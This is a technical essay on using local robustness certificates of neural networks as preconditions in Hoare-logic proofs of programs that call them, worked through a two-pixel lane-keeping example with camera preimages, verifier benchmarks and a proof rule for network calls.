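# Turning local robustness certificates of neural networks into preconditions for program proofs

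## What a robustness certificate proves and what a Hoare triple needs

A neural network is a program whose parameters are set by training on examples. It turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel brightnesses in a camera frame, into another, such as a score for each kind of object the frame might show. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, trace much of the worry about such programs to a finding by Szegedy and colleagues that imperceptible changes to pixels can change the decisions of even the most accurate networks. Researchers responded with neural network verifiers, which are tools that prove that a network's output stays the same, or within a bound, for every input in a stated set. When that set is a small region around one chosen input, the proof is a local robustness certificate and the set is its certified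 region.

Proofs about ordinary programs are much older than proofs about neural networks. As Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Alan Turing proved a factorial routine correct in 1949 by proving a lemma for each instruction and combining the lemmas, and program proofs still follow that style. Such a proof is about program states, meaning the values of the program's variables. In software that steers a car, those values include physical quantities such as position, heading and speed.

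Cars, aircraft and robots now run programs that call neural networks. Proving such a program safe may require a fact about physical distances, even with a valid robustness certificate for the network's input pixels.

### Networks, regions and the standard query

In a proof, a network is a function f : ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ. Albarghouthi represents it as a graph without cycles, in which each node applies a function to the outputs of the nodes that feed it. Some nodes multiply their inputs by constants and add the results. Others apply a fixed non-linear function, very often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A classifier usually has one output per class, and its answer is the class with the largest output.

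Certified regions are nearly always simple shapes. The most common is a norm ball, which contains all inputs within distance ε of a centre x0. Under the ℓ∞ norm, distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the ball contains every image in which no pixel differs from its value in x0 by more than ε. A box is slightly more general because each coordinate has its own interval.

Most verifiers take queries of one form, which Cordeiro and colleagues write with a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the output:

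> for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

For local robustness, P(x) is ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε, and Q holds if f(x) is within a small δ of f(x0) or, for a classifier, if x and x0 get the same class. The verifier either finds a counterexample, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, or proves that none exists.

A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query instead of sometimes returning "unknown". Soundness matters far more for a program proof, because an unsound verifier can introduce a false premise without anyone noticing, while an "unknown" result leaves a visible gap.

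Neural network verifiers fall into two broad families. Constraint-based verifiers translate the network and the negation of the property into one logical formula and pass it to a solver. Each ReLU becomes a pair of implications: if the input is positive, the output equals the input, and otherwise the output is zero. Albarghouthi shows that this translation captures exactly the behaviour of a piecewise linear network, which makes the method complete. However, the solver's problem is NP-complete. Abstraction-based verifiers pass a whole set of inputs through the network at once and keep a simple shape that contains every value those inputs can produce. This is fast, but the shape may also contain values that no input produces, so the verifier may fail to prove a true property.

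### A certificate by hand

Take a network with two pixels, x = (x1, x2), each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and two hidden units:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
```

Its answer f(x) is +1 if h1 − h2 is positive and −1 otherwise. At the centre x0 = (0.7, 0.3) the hidden units are h1 = 0.4 and h2 = 0, so the answer is +1. Let ε = 0.19. Interval propagation, the simplest abstraction-based method, replaces every number with an interval and carries the intervals forward:

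```
x1       in [0.51, 0.89]
x2       in [0.11, 0.49]
x1 − x2  in [0.51 − 0.49, 0.89 − 0.11] = [0.02, 0.78]
x2 − x1  in [−0.78, −0.02]
h1       in [0.02, 0.78]
h2       in [0, 0]
h1 − h2  in [0.02, 0.78]
```

The lower bound of the last interval is above zero, so the answer is +1 at all of the infinitely many points in the ball. The whole certificate is seven lines of arithmetic. The radius could not be much larger, because at ε = 0.2 the ball would include (0.5, 0.5), where h1 − h2 is zero and the answer is −1.

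Intervals lose no precision here, which is unusual. They do lose precision if we keep the same centre, widen the ball to ε = 0.25, and try to prove that h1 + h2 never exceeds 0.95. Now x1 − x2 ranges over [−0.10, 0.90], so h1 lies in [0, 0.90] and h2 in [0, 0.10]. Adding the upper ends gives 1.00, so the proof fails even though the property is true. The two units are never positive at the same time, so their sum is |x1 − x2|, which is at most 0.90, but two separate intervals cannot represent this relationship.

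Linear bound propagation fixes this by keeping a linear bound on each unit in terms of the inputs. If d = x1 − x2, a straight line above the ReLU curve, from one end of its input range to the other, gives h1 ≤ 0.9d + 0.09 and h2 ≤ −0.1d + 0.09. The sum is then at most 0.8d + 0.18, which peaks at 0.90 when d = 0.9. This bound is enough for the proof, and in this case it is exact.

Branch and bound instead cuts the region into cases and bounds each one. When d ≥ 0, h2 is zero and the sum is at most 0.90, and when d < 0, h1 is zero and the sum is at most 0.10. Splitting every ReLU whose input can change sign leaves a linear problem in each case, so the method is complete for ReLU networks. However, k such ReLUs can produce 2ᵏ cases. Practical verifiers combine the two techniques and split only where the linear bounds are too loose.

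### The answer is constant, but is it right?

The certificate at (0.7, 0.3) proves that the network's answer does not change within the ball, but it does not prove that +1 is the right answer. If the two outputs are swapped, so that the network answers −1 whenever h1 − h2 is positive, the intervals stay the same and the new network is constant on the ball with the opposite answer. Even a network that outputs +1 for every input has a robustness certificate of every radius around every point.

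To get from constancy to correctness takes two more premises. Let y0 be the label that a person attached to the centre.

```
constancy:  f(x) = f(x0) for every x in the ball
centre:     f(x0) = y0
label fit:  y0 is the right answer for every x in the ball
```

The verifier supplies the first line, and running the network once on x0 settles the second. The third is an assumption that no verifier can discharge, because there is usually nothing to check it against. Albarghouthi argues that full functional correctness is an unrealistic goal for deep learning generally, because people train networks for tasks such as recognising cats when nobody can define those tasks mathematically. Robustness is popular partly because it can be stated without such a definition.

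The assumption can fail. Suppose someone deploys the two-pixel network where +1 is the right answer only if the left pixel is brighter than the right one by at least 0.1. The point (0.51, 0.49) lies inside the certified ball, so the certificate guarantees that the network outputs +1 there, which is wrong because the right answer is −1.

The label premise becomes less plausible as the radius grows. Image benchmarks often use ε = 2/255, which is two steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale, and so small a change is unlikely to turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. The toy radius of 0.19 is about 48 steps. A larger ball is more useful in a program proof because more of the camera's images might fall inside it, but it requires a stronger assumption about labels.

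The ball is also not guaranteed to contain the inputs that matter. A specification should cover the images the network will receive in operation, but Cordeiro and colleagues observe that in most cases nobody has a precise definition of that set. The usual substitute is a union of small regions around the training inputs. Most points in such a region are images with arbitrary pixel noise that a camera may never produce, while a photograph of the same scene taken from slightly to the left can easily lie outside the region.

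### How far verifiers scale

Real networks have thousands to millions of parameters, and the best current evidence on how verifiers handle networks of this size comes from an annual contest. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for thirteen tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. A tool solves an instance by proving the property or producing a valid counterexample.

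The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Like the other leading tools, it runs linear bound propagation on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search. Its results vary a good deal from benchmark to benchmark:

| Benchmark | Network | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision advice for aircraft) | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | 186 of 186 |
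| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million parameters, about 150,000 inputs | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers (small photographs) | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 123 of 200 |
| Challenging certified training (small photographs) | six convolutional networks | 38 of 60 |

The ACAS Xu row shows how much faster verification has become. Each query had a limit of 116 seconds, whereas some of the original verification runs took days and others never finished. The remaining rows show that parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. Some VGG16 queries perturb a single pixel, which leaves most of that very large network undisturbed, while the transformers are tiny but use many operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

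None of these figures is the share of images for which a certificate exists. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes every instance that a basic bound method could prove, and the last benchmark oversamples instances on which α,β-CROWN ran for a long time or timed out. The larger experiment behind that last benchmark gives a better idea of how often certification ordinarily succeeds. It covered 10,000 test images for each of six networks, all trained to be easy to certify. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the standard-width network for ε = 2/255 classified 83.54% of the images correctly. Its certified accuracy, the share of images both classified correctly and certified, was 66.04%. At ε = 8/255 the corresponding figures were 57.19% and 35.49%. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 queries were still undecided after 1,000 seconds.

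A program proof takes the verifier's verdict as a premise, so the verifier's soundness matters too. Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect result for the winner and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, though these counts include faulty or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than the winner. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had filtered out nearly every instance with a counterexample, and they warn that a tool that wrongly answered "holds" could therefore go unnoticed. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for Vibecheck, which came second overall and which its two developers produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. That record doesn't prove the tool is sound, and in the longer term the organisers aim to require solvers to output, for each "holds"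 verdict, evidence that a separate program can check.

### What VNN-LIB can express

Contest entrants read the network from a file in the ONNX format and the property from a file in VNN-LIB, the common query language of the field. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample. To prove that something holds for all inputs, the author negates it and hopes that the solver answers "unsatisfiable". For the two-pixel network, with Y standing for h1 − h2, the query looks like this in the current version, leaving out the line that declares the version number:

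```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.51))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.89))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.11))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.49))
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
```

The first four assertions describe the ball and the last one a wrong answer. No input satisfies all five, which is the certificate again.

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB allowed only one network with one input and one output, and it had no formal syntax, so different solvers accepted different dialects. Cordeiro and colleagues also complained that a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics took a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for an image classifier with 792 inputs. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) address many of the complaints about the language itself in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. Version 2.0 allows several networks in one query, networks with several inputs and outputs, and constraints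 on hidden units. It also has numeric types and a formal semantics checked in the proof assistant Agda. The type "real" in the query above lets the solver treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, although the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. Every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 already came with a version 2.0 specification.

The remaining limits matter more for program proofs. Assertions have no quantifiers and are built from additions, subtractions, multiplications and comparisons of numbers. Every variable is an input, output or hidden value of some declared network. The language has no program variables, assignments or loops. It also lacks sines and cosines, which makes properties involving angles awkward to express. The designers of a power-grid benchmark needed trigonometric functions and built them into the network file, as Ladner and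 colleagues describe. The same approach could in principle model a camera in a query, since version 2.0 would accept a second network that turns positions into images, with assertions that equate its output to the input of f. Someone would still have to supply that second network and argue that it resembles the real camera.

### Program states and Hoare triples

Program proofs can use Hoare triples, which Tony Hoare published in 1969, to state claims about programs. A triple {P} c {Q} means that if the precondition P holds before the program c runs, and c terminates, then the postcondition Q holds afterwards. P and Q are predicates over program states.

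Here is a two-line program for keeping a car in its lane. The variable p is the car's offset from the lane centre in metres, positive to the left, and u is a sideways correction that the car carries out within one control step.

```
u := −0.5 · p
p := p + u
```

The claim to prove is {|p| ≤ 0.7} u := −0.5·p; p := p + u {|p| ≤ 0.35}, which means that a car within 0.7 m of the centre ends the step within 0.35 m of it. The proof works backwards from the postcondition. The second assignment replaces p with p + u, so |p + u| ≤ 0.35 must hold before it. The first assignment sets u to −0.5p, so |p − 0.5p| ≤ 0.35 must hold before that. This simplifies to |p| ≤ 0.7, which is the precondition.

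The conditions of separate triples rarely match exactly, so proofs use the rule of consequence to strengthen a precondition or weaken a postcondition. If {P} c {Q} holds, P′ implies P, and Q implies Q′, then {P′} c {Q′} also holds.

Control software repeats its steps indefinitely, so proving any fixed number of them is not enough. The standard tool is a loop invariant, an assertion I that holds after a pass through the loop body whenever it held before that pass. If I also holds before the first pass, it holds after every pass. For the lane program, |p| ≤ 0.7 is an invariant. The postcondition of the triple above, |p| ≤ 0.35, implies |p| ≤ 0.7, so the rule of consequence gives {|p| ≤ 0.7} body {|p| ≤ 0.7}.

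### The certificate is already a triple, over the wrong variables

Now let the two-pixel network take part. The program receives a camera image x, asks the network which side of the lane the car is on, and moves the car 0.35 m the other way:

```
a := f(x)
p := p − 0.35 · a
```

The target is the same as before: start with |p| ≤ 0.7 and finish with |p| ≤ 0.35. Working backwards through the second line, |p − 0.35a| ≤ 0.35 must hold once the network has answered. If a = +1, this requires p to be between 0 and 0.7, and if a = −1 it requires p to be between −0.7 and 0. The network therefore has to output +1 when the car is left of centre and −1 when it is right of centre (at exactly zero either answer will do). For the left side, the proof needs

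> {0 < p ≤ 0.7} a := f(x) {a = +1}.

The hand calculation produced

> {‖x − x0‖∞ ≤ 0.19} a := f(x) {a = +1}.

The certificate and the required Hoare triple have the same command and postcondition. A certificate is already a Hoare triple, and Albarghouthi writes robustness in this notation, with a condition on pixel differences as the precondition, a call to the network as the command, and "same class" as the postcondition. He leaves out Hoare's deduction rules, which aren't necessary in a book about networks alone. A proof about the surrounding program needs these rules to join one triple to the next.

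The rule of consequence can't turn the certificate into the triple that the proof needs, because 0 < p ≤ 0.7 does not imply ‖x − x0‖∞ ≤ 0.19. In the logic, p and x are unrelated variables. For example, the state with p = 0.5 and x = (0.1, 0.9) satisfies the first condition and violates the second. In that state the network outputs −1 and the program moves the car from 0.5 m to 0.85 m, out of the range that the invariant was meant to protect.

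Adding the pixel condition to the program's precondition gives a triple with both 0 < p ≤ 0.7 and ‖x − x0‖∞ ≤ 0.19 in the first braces. This triple is valid but useless, because nothing earlier in the proof can establish the pixel condition. The code before the network call establishes facts about positions and speeds, and no assignment in it computes x, which comes from the camera. The loop invariant cannot establish the condition either, because the next pass brings a new image, and knowing that |p| ≤ 0.35 does not constrain its pixels.

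A run-time test can establish that the certificate applies, but not that the network's output is safe. The program can inspect x, so it could compute ‖x − x0‖∞ and call the network only when the result is at most 0.19. The certificate then guarantees a = +1. But the second line of the program is safe with a = +1 only if the car is left of centre, and membership of the ball implies nothing about where the car is. The proof therefore still needs the label premise from the constancy argument, now as a statement about the car's position in metres.

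This problem hardly arises for networks such as ACAS Xu, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds, because a box of inputs already constrains physical quantities. For a network that takes camera images, the proof needs a further premise, x = g(s, e), to relate the image x to the state s. The observation map g gives the image that state s produces under environment conditions e, such as lighting and weather. Cordeiro and colleagues call the distance between objects in the problem and the network's input vectors the embedding gap, and treat it as a challenge in its own right.

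## The map from physical states to network inputs

The observation map g combines the road, the weather and the camera into one function of the state s and the environment conditions e. A proof that uses g must specify the set E of environment conditions it allows. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) also describes a vehicle's camera as a function of the state and an outside input.

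Whoever writes the proof chooses which quantities belong to the state s and which belong to e. In a car with a light meter, for example, brightness could be part of s. Preconditions could then refer to brightness, but earlier code would have to ensure that they hold.

### Two preimages of a certified region

One state can produce many images, one for each e in E. Some may fall inside a certified region R and others outside it, so "the states that correspond to R" can mean two different sets:

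```
universal preimage    Pre∀(R) = { s : g(s, e) is in R for every e in E }
existential preimage  Pre∃(R) = { s : g(s, e) is in R for at least one e in E }
```

If E is nonempty, the universal preimage lies inside the existential one. The two coincide when every state produces exactly one image. Mathematicians who study set-valued functions make the same distinction with different terms and notation. *On definable multifunctions and Łojasiewicz inequalities* (2016) calls the universal preimage "lower" and the existential one "weak", and *On Lebesgue Theorem for multivalued functions of two variables* marks the universal one with a superscript plus sign.

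The universal preimage turns a certificate into a statement about states:

> If f(x) = c for every x in R, then f(g(s, e)) = c for every s in Pre∀(R) and every e in E.

To prove it, take any s in Pre∀(R) and any e in E. Then g(s, e) lies in R by the definition of the universal preimage. The certificate guarantees that f outputs c everywhere in R, so f(g(s, e)) = c. The argument holds for any shape of R, any network design and any kind of sensor.

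As a Hoare triple, the result is

> {s in Pre∀(R)} x := g(s, e); a := f(x) {a = c},

where e may be any member of E. The program does not choose e, so the camera step is nondeterministic: the same state can lead to different images. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, introduced weakest preconditions for programs of this kind. The weakest precondition of a command is the least restrictive assertion that guarantees a given postcondition whichever way the choices fall. Pre∀(R) is the weakest precondition of the camera step for the postcondition "x is in R".

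This also makes the label premise easier to check, because the answer c now has to be right only for the states in Pre∀(R) rather than for every image in the ball. In the lane program, we can check this from the sign of the car's offset.

### A camera for the two-pixel network

Let d be the car's lateral offset in metres, the quantity that the lane programs stored in p, and let it range over [−2, 2]. The light varies too, and shifts both pixels by the same amount b, with |b| ≤ 0.05. The camera is

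```
g(d, b) = (0.5 + 0.2d + b,  0.5 − 0.2d + b)
```

At d = 1 and normal brightness (b = 0), the image is (0.7, 0.3), the centre of the ball certified earlier with ε = 0.19. The difference between the pixels is 0.4d at any brightness, so the network correctly outputs +1 for every positive offset.

An image lies in the ball when both pixels are within 0.19 of the centre:

```
|0.2(d − 1) + b| ≤ 0.19   and   |−0.2(d − 1) + b| ≤ 0.19
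```

Whatever the signs of d − 1 and b, in one of these lines the two terms push the same way, and their sizes add. The two conditions together therefore amount to

> 0.2|d − 1| + |b| ≤ 0.19.

For the universal preimage this must hold at the worst brightness, |b| = 0.05. That leaves 0.14 for the offset, so |d − 1| ≤ 0.7 and d lies in [0.3, 1.7]. For the existential preimage the best brightness is enough. With b = 0, |d − 1| ≤ 0.95 and d lies in [0.05, 1.95]. The certificate thus supports the triple

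> {0.3 ≤ d ≤ 1.7} x := g(d, b); a := f(x) {a = +1}.

To convert the radius from pixel values to metres, we subtract the largest pixel change the environment can cause, then divide by the change in pixel value per metre. Here this gives (0.19 − 0.05)/0.2 = 0.7 m on either side of the centre. Typical benchmark radii are much smaller. Even ε = 8/255, about 0.031, is less than the brightness allowance of 0.05, so the universal preimage of such a ball is empty. With constant light, the preimage would extend 16 cm on either side for ε = 8/255 and 4 cm for ε = 2/255.

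### Why the existential preimage is not a precondition

At d = 0.05 and normal brightness, the image is (0.51, 0.49), a corner of the ball. With b = 0.05, the image is (0.56, 0.54), which lies outside the ball. The state belongs to the existential preimage because of the first image, but the certificate does not cover the second.

The two-pixel network happens to output +1 on both. Another network, which ignores the left pixel and outputs +1 whenever the right pixel is below 0.5, has the same certificate because the right pixel never exceeds 0.49 in the ball. On the image (0.56, 0.54), however, it outputs −1, and the lane program moves the car from 0.05 m to 0.40 m, beyond the 0.35 m that the postcondition allows. A proof that used [0.05, 1.95] as its precondition would also go through for this network, but its conclusion would be false.

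### The band that no ball reaches

The lane program requires the answer +1 for all offsets from just above 0 to 0.7 m, but the ball around d = 1 covers only those from 0.3 m up. A larger ball around the image at d = 2, which is (0.9, 0.1), does not help. The certificate holds there for ε = 0.39, and the preimage calculation gives |d − 2| ≤ 1.7. After the cut at 2 m, the covered range is [0.3, 2], which extends the upper end but still starts at 0.3 m.

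In fact no collection of balls centred on normal-brightness images gets below 0.25 m. Suppose a ball has its centre at the image for some offset k > 0 and the certified answer +1. Its most dangerous corner is the one where the left pixel is as dark, and the right pixel as bright, as the ball permits. There the difference between the pixels is 0.4k − 2ε. This must be positive, so ε < 0.2k. Now put the car at an offset d > 0 with b = 0.05. Its image lies in the ball only if

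```
0.2|d − k| + 0.05 ≤ ε < 0.2k
```

Since |d − k| is at least k − d, this requires 0.2(k − d) + 0.05 < 0.2k, which simplifies to d > 0.25. For any smaller positive offset the brightest image lies in none of the balls, however many there are. The mirror-image argument applies to the right of the lane centre, so the uncovered band is |d| ≤ 0.25. (The end point −0.25 can just be reached, because the network answers −1 at a tie.)

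The network makes no mistakes in this band, and the loss comes from the shape of the certified region. A change of light brightens or darkens both pixels together, so the resulting images lie along a line. A ball that contains both ends of that line must also contain images in which one pixel brightens while the other darkens. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) object to pixel-norm perturbations in general because many real effects have few dimensions, and a norm ball does not capture that structure.

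Balls centred on brighter and darker images can recover part of the band. At d = 0.1, three balls of radius 0.019, centred on the images with b = −0.033, 0 and 0.033, together contain every image the car can see. No single ball contains them all, so the state belongs to the universal preimage of the union but not to that of any single ball. A proof that converts each ball into a range of offsets before joining the ranges would leave out this state.

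The number of balls needed rises steeply towards the lane centre. If a ball contains the images of offset d at brightness shifts b1 < b2, it also contains the point with the left pixel of the darker image and the right pixel of the brighter one. The difference between the pixels at that point is 0.4d − (b2 − b1), which must stay positive. Each ball therefore covers a range of brightness shifts shorter than 0.4d. The full range is 0.1, so the state needs more than 0.25/d balls. At 1 cm from the centre that means at least 26, and no finite number covers the whole band.

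Sensor noise widens it. Let each pixel also vary independently by up to 0.02. The worst case now uses up 0.07 of the radius, which leaves 0.12, and the universal preimage of the original ball shrinks from [0.3, 1.7] to [0.4, 1.6]. The existential preimage grows instead, because favourable noise can push more images into the ball:

| | Brightness only | Brightness and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Positive offsets with a guaranteed right answer | d > 0 | d > 0.1 |
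| Universal preimage, ball around d = 1 | [0.3, 1.7] | [0.4, 1.6] |
| Existential preimage, same ball | [0.05, 1.95] | [−0.05, 2] |
| Limit for all balls centred on normal-brightness images | d > 0.25 | d > 0.35 |

With noise, the existential preimage includes states on the wrong side of the lane. At d = −0.05 the noise-free image is (0.49, 0.51), and noise can turn it into (0.51, 0.49), which lies in the ball. The certificate then guarantees the answer +1 for a car right of centre.

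### Three lemmas

The toy proof has three parts. The verifier certified a ball, the preimage calculation turned the ball into a range of offsets, and the rest of the proof must follow from the program's arithmetic. Cordeiro and colleagues split proofs about programs that call networks in the same way, and Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) describe this split most fully in *Vehicle*.

They start from a program with a gap in it, written here as C[·]. The gap calls for a function from meaningful objects, such as positions in metres, to meaningful results, such as a change of speed. Nobody knows how to write that function, so a network f takes its place. An embedding function, embed, converts the objects into the numbers that the network accepts, and an unembedding function, unembed, converts its outputs back. The complete program is C[unembed ∘ f ∘ embed], where ∘ means that the function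 on the right runs first. The proof consists of three lemmas:

```
network lemma     N(f)
embedding lemma   for every network f′:  N(f′) implies S(unembed ∘ f′ ∘ embed)
program lemma     for every function h:  S(h) implies T(C[h])
```

N is the network property, a statement about vectors. S is the solution property, which describes the same behaviour in meaningful units. T is the program property, the claim we want to prove. In the lane example, N could be "f answers +1 everywhere in the ball around (0.7, 0.3)" and S could be "the answer is +1 whenever 0.3 ≤ d ≤ 1.7". T is the triple with precondition |p| ≤ 0.7 and postcondition |p| ≤ 0.35. This S is too weak to imply T, because T also depends on the right answer at smaller offsets and on the other side of the lane.

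The embedding lemma must hold for every network f that satisfies N, so its proof can use nothing else about f. The result about universal preimages meets this condition, with the camera as the embedding. The existential version does not, because the network that ignores its left pixel satisfies N but gives the wrong answer at an offset in the existential preimage.

The split allows each lemma to be proved with a suitable tool. Interactive theorem provers, in which a person builds a proof that the machine checks, suit the program lemma. They work poorly for networks, so specialised verifiers are used for the network lemma. Daggitt and colleagues put the largest network verified purely in an interactive theorem prover at a few hundred neurons, compared with up to millions for specialised verifiers.

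Neither network verifiers nor interactive provers suit the embedding lemma. Network verifiers cannot reason about discrete values or about the arbitrary computation inside an embedding function. An interactive prover can, but the user would have to write out N by hand as a condition on what may be tens of thousands of unitless inputs. In the slides for their seminar talk *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (2025), Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues list a suitable prover beside each of the other two lemmas and three question marks beside this one. This lack of a practical method is the embedding gap, which they try to close with Vehicle, their specification language.

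### From scaling to discrete values to cameras

The size of the gap depends on the embedding. The easiest case is normalisation, which rescales inputs to a standard range because networks train better on such data. In Vehicle's example of a car in a cross-wind, the embedding maps a sensor reading r, between −4 and 4 metres, to (r + 4)/8. This map is one-to-one, so the universal and existential preimages are the same set. Intervals in metres also convert exactly to intervals of network inputs and back. For example, applying the formula to both ends of |r| ≤ 3.25 gives the interval from 0.09375 to 0.90625.

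This correspondence fails for discrete values. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input with two possible values, Yes and No, encoded as 0.0 and 1.0. The exact condition on the network's input is "x = 0 or x = 1". Verifiers handle each "or" by splitting into cases, so the number of combinations doubles with each such input and reaches 1,024 with ten. The usual shortcut is to use the single interval 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which also admits numbers such as 0.97 that represent neither Yes nor No.

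The shortcut of verifying the whole interval is sound, since any property proved for the interval holds for Yes and for No. If the verifier finds a counterexample at 0.5, however, the program may still be correct, because 0.5 never occurs. A ball of radius 0.1 around 0.0 contains only one meaningful value of this input, so for this input the certificate adds nothing to running the network once on Yes.

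When the input comes from a camera, no code computes the embedding. Akinwande and colleagues note that a camera has no closed-form description, and *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise starts from the lack of any analytical model from physical state to image, so there is no formula to invert. The network's input also has far more dimensions than the physical state. In the colour version of an emergency-braking benchmark that Akinwande and colleagues use, the state is a distance and a speed, while the network receives 3,073 numbers, made up of a 32 × 32 pixel frame in three colours and the speed. The images for a range of distances form a thin, curved set in that space, and a ball or box fits it poorly.

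Photographs cannot replace the formula in determining the universal preimage, which is the one that matters. A photograph inside R proves only that its state is in the existential preimage. If a photograph falls outside R, its state is not in the universal preimage, but no finite number of photographs can prove that a state is in it, because a change in lighting might still move the image out of R.

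If someone does supply a formula for g, part of the embedding gap closes. The CAISAR platform compiles one specification for many verifiers, and *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes how it can move arithmetic on the inputs into the network file as extra operations. The two-pixel camera would become one more layer in front of f, with d and b as the new inputs. Linear bound propagation then preserves the cancellation of b and proves the answer +1 for all offsets from 0.01 to 2 m in a single query. Plain interval propagation does not preserve it, so its lower bound on the difference between the pixels is 0.4d − 0.1, and offsets below 0.25 m are again unproved.

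### The fidelity premise

Every result so far is about images of the form g(s, e) with e in E. The real car receives images from a real camera. To carry the guarantee over, the proof needs one more assumption, the fidelity premise:

> For every state s that satisfies the precondition, every input the real sensor can produce in s equals g(s, e) for some e in E.

Suppose the car is half a metre right of centre, where the formula gives (0.4, 0.6) at normal brightness. Sunlight brightens the left pixel by 0.3 and a shadow darkens the right one by 0.3. The image becomes (0.7, 0.3), the centre of the certified ball. The network outputs +1, as certified, and the program steers the car further right, to 0.85 m right of centre. The certificate is valid, the preimages are correct, and a run-time check that the image lies in the ball would pass. The only false premise is the one about the camera, since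 no brightness shift produces that image from that state.

A larger E makes the premise easier to believe but the precondition smaller. If the allowed brightness shift doubles to 0.10, the universal preimage of the ball around d = 1 shrinks from [0.3, 1.7] to [0.55, 1.45]. At 0.19 it is a single point, and beyond that it is empty. Geng and colleagues instead let the image depend on the state alone. They object to camera models with an added random input because its range has no physical meaning and the verifier must then consider images that the camera never produces. Akinwande and colleagues reply that a model with one image per state leaves out the environmental variation that makes the problem hard. The single-image model leaves the verifier fewer images to check, but it makes the fidelity premise least plausible for a real outdoor camera.

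The premise need not be exact if someone can bound the error. The pixel noise of 0.02 could also represent error in the formula. If every real pixel is within 0.02 of the predicted value for some allowed brightness, the range [0.4, 1.6] is still a valid precondition for the answer +1. But the bound has to hold for every image, and the available evidence is mostly averages. Geng and colleagues report mean errors on images held back from training. Akinwande and colleagues also measure average error on held-out frames, which come from a simulator, and acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates their model to the camera it replaces. The average error can be low even when a few frames have large errors, and one such frame is enough to invalidate the triple.

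## Proof rules for a program that calls a network

With an observation map available, a program proof can treat sensing and classification as three commands:

```
e := any element of E
x := g(s, e)
y := f(x)
```

The first command picks the light, weather and sensor noise. The second produces the image, and the third stores the network's answer in y. One rule covers all three:

```
image premise     g(s, e) is in R, for every s that satisfies P and every e in E
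network premise   f(x) is in Y, for every x in R
--------------------------------------------------------------------------------
conclusion        {P} e := any element of E; x := g(s, e); y := f(x) {P and y is in Y}
```

Here P is a state-level assertion, R is a certified region and Y is a set of outputs, such as {+1}. The verifier supplies the network premise. The image premise concerns only the camera and holds exactly when P lies inside the universal preimage of R. P must not mention e, x or y, because the commands overwrite them.

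The rule is sound because the image premise ensures that x is in R, and the network premise then ensures that y is in Y. A universal preimage works as a precondition for the same reason. None of the three commands assigns to s or any other variable in P, so P still holds at the end. The commands always terminate because a network is a graph without cycles.

In principle, the rule can prove any true conclusion of its form. We can take R to be the exact set of images that the states in P produce, and both premises then hold. The lane example lost states near the centre because we had to use a ball in place of that set.

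### The physical state as a ghost variable

The lane controller has variables for the image and the network's answer, but none for the car's true offset d. The offset appears only in the proof, as a ghost variable, which the running code never reads. Ghost variables normally don't affect the program, so a compiler can delete them. This one does affect it, because the camera line reads it and the line that moves the car changes it. Those two lines model the outside world, and only the lines between them are code.

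Whoever writes the proof must therefore check that the controller uses d only through x. If the third command were "y := the sign of d", the proof would be short and valid, but nobody could build that controller with this camera.

The command "e := any element of E" is a nondeterministic choice, and the triple must hold for every element that could be chosen. The triple therefore covers conditions that depend on the situation or repeat, as well as independent random noise. For example, the glare may be worst exactly where the road bends, or the same bad light may return on every pass of a loop. But a condition that occurs once in a million frames counts as much as an everyday one, so a triple that tolerates a small failure probability needs different rules.

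The claim that the call leaves the state unchanged assumes that f computes an output and writes to nothing else. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2021) make this assumption explicitly in *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, which analyzes C programs that call networks. The claim also assumes that the physical state stays fixed during the call, but a real car keeps moving while the network computes. If the car drifts sideways at 0.2 m/s and the network takes 0.1 s to answer, the offset changes by 2 cm before the car reacts. The proof has to include that drift in the disturbance in the next command.

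### Combining certificates

A useful proof needs several certificates. Suppose certificate number i covers the region Rᵢ with outputs in Yᵢ, and the assertion Pᵢ satisfies the image premise for Rᵢ. With k certificates, the three commands satisfy

> {true} e := any element of E; x := g(s, e); y := f(x) {(P₁ implies y is in Y₁) and … and (Pₖ implies y is in Yₖ)}.

For each i, if the state satisfies Pᵢ, the call rule gives y in Yᵢ. Otherwise, the implication is true because its first half is false. Hoare logic allows postconditions proved separately for the same program and precondition to be joined with "and", which gives the whole line.

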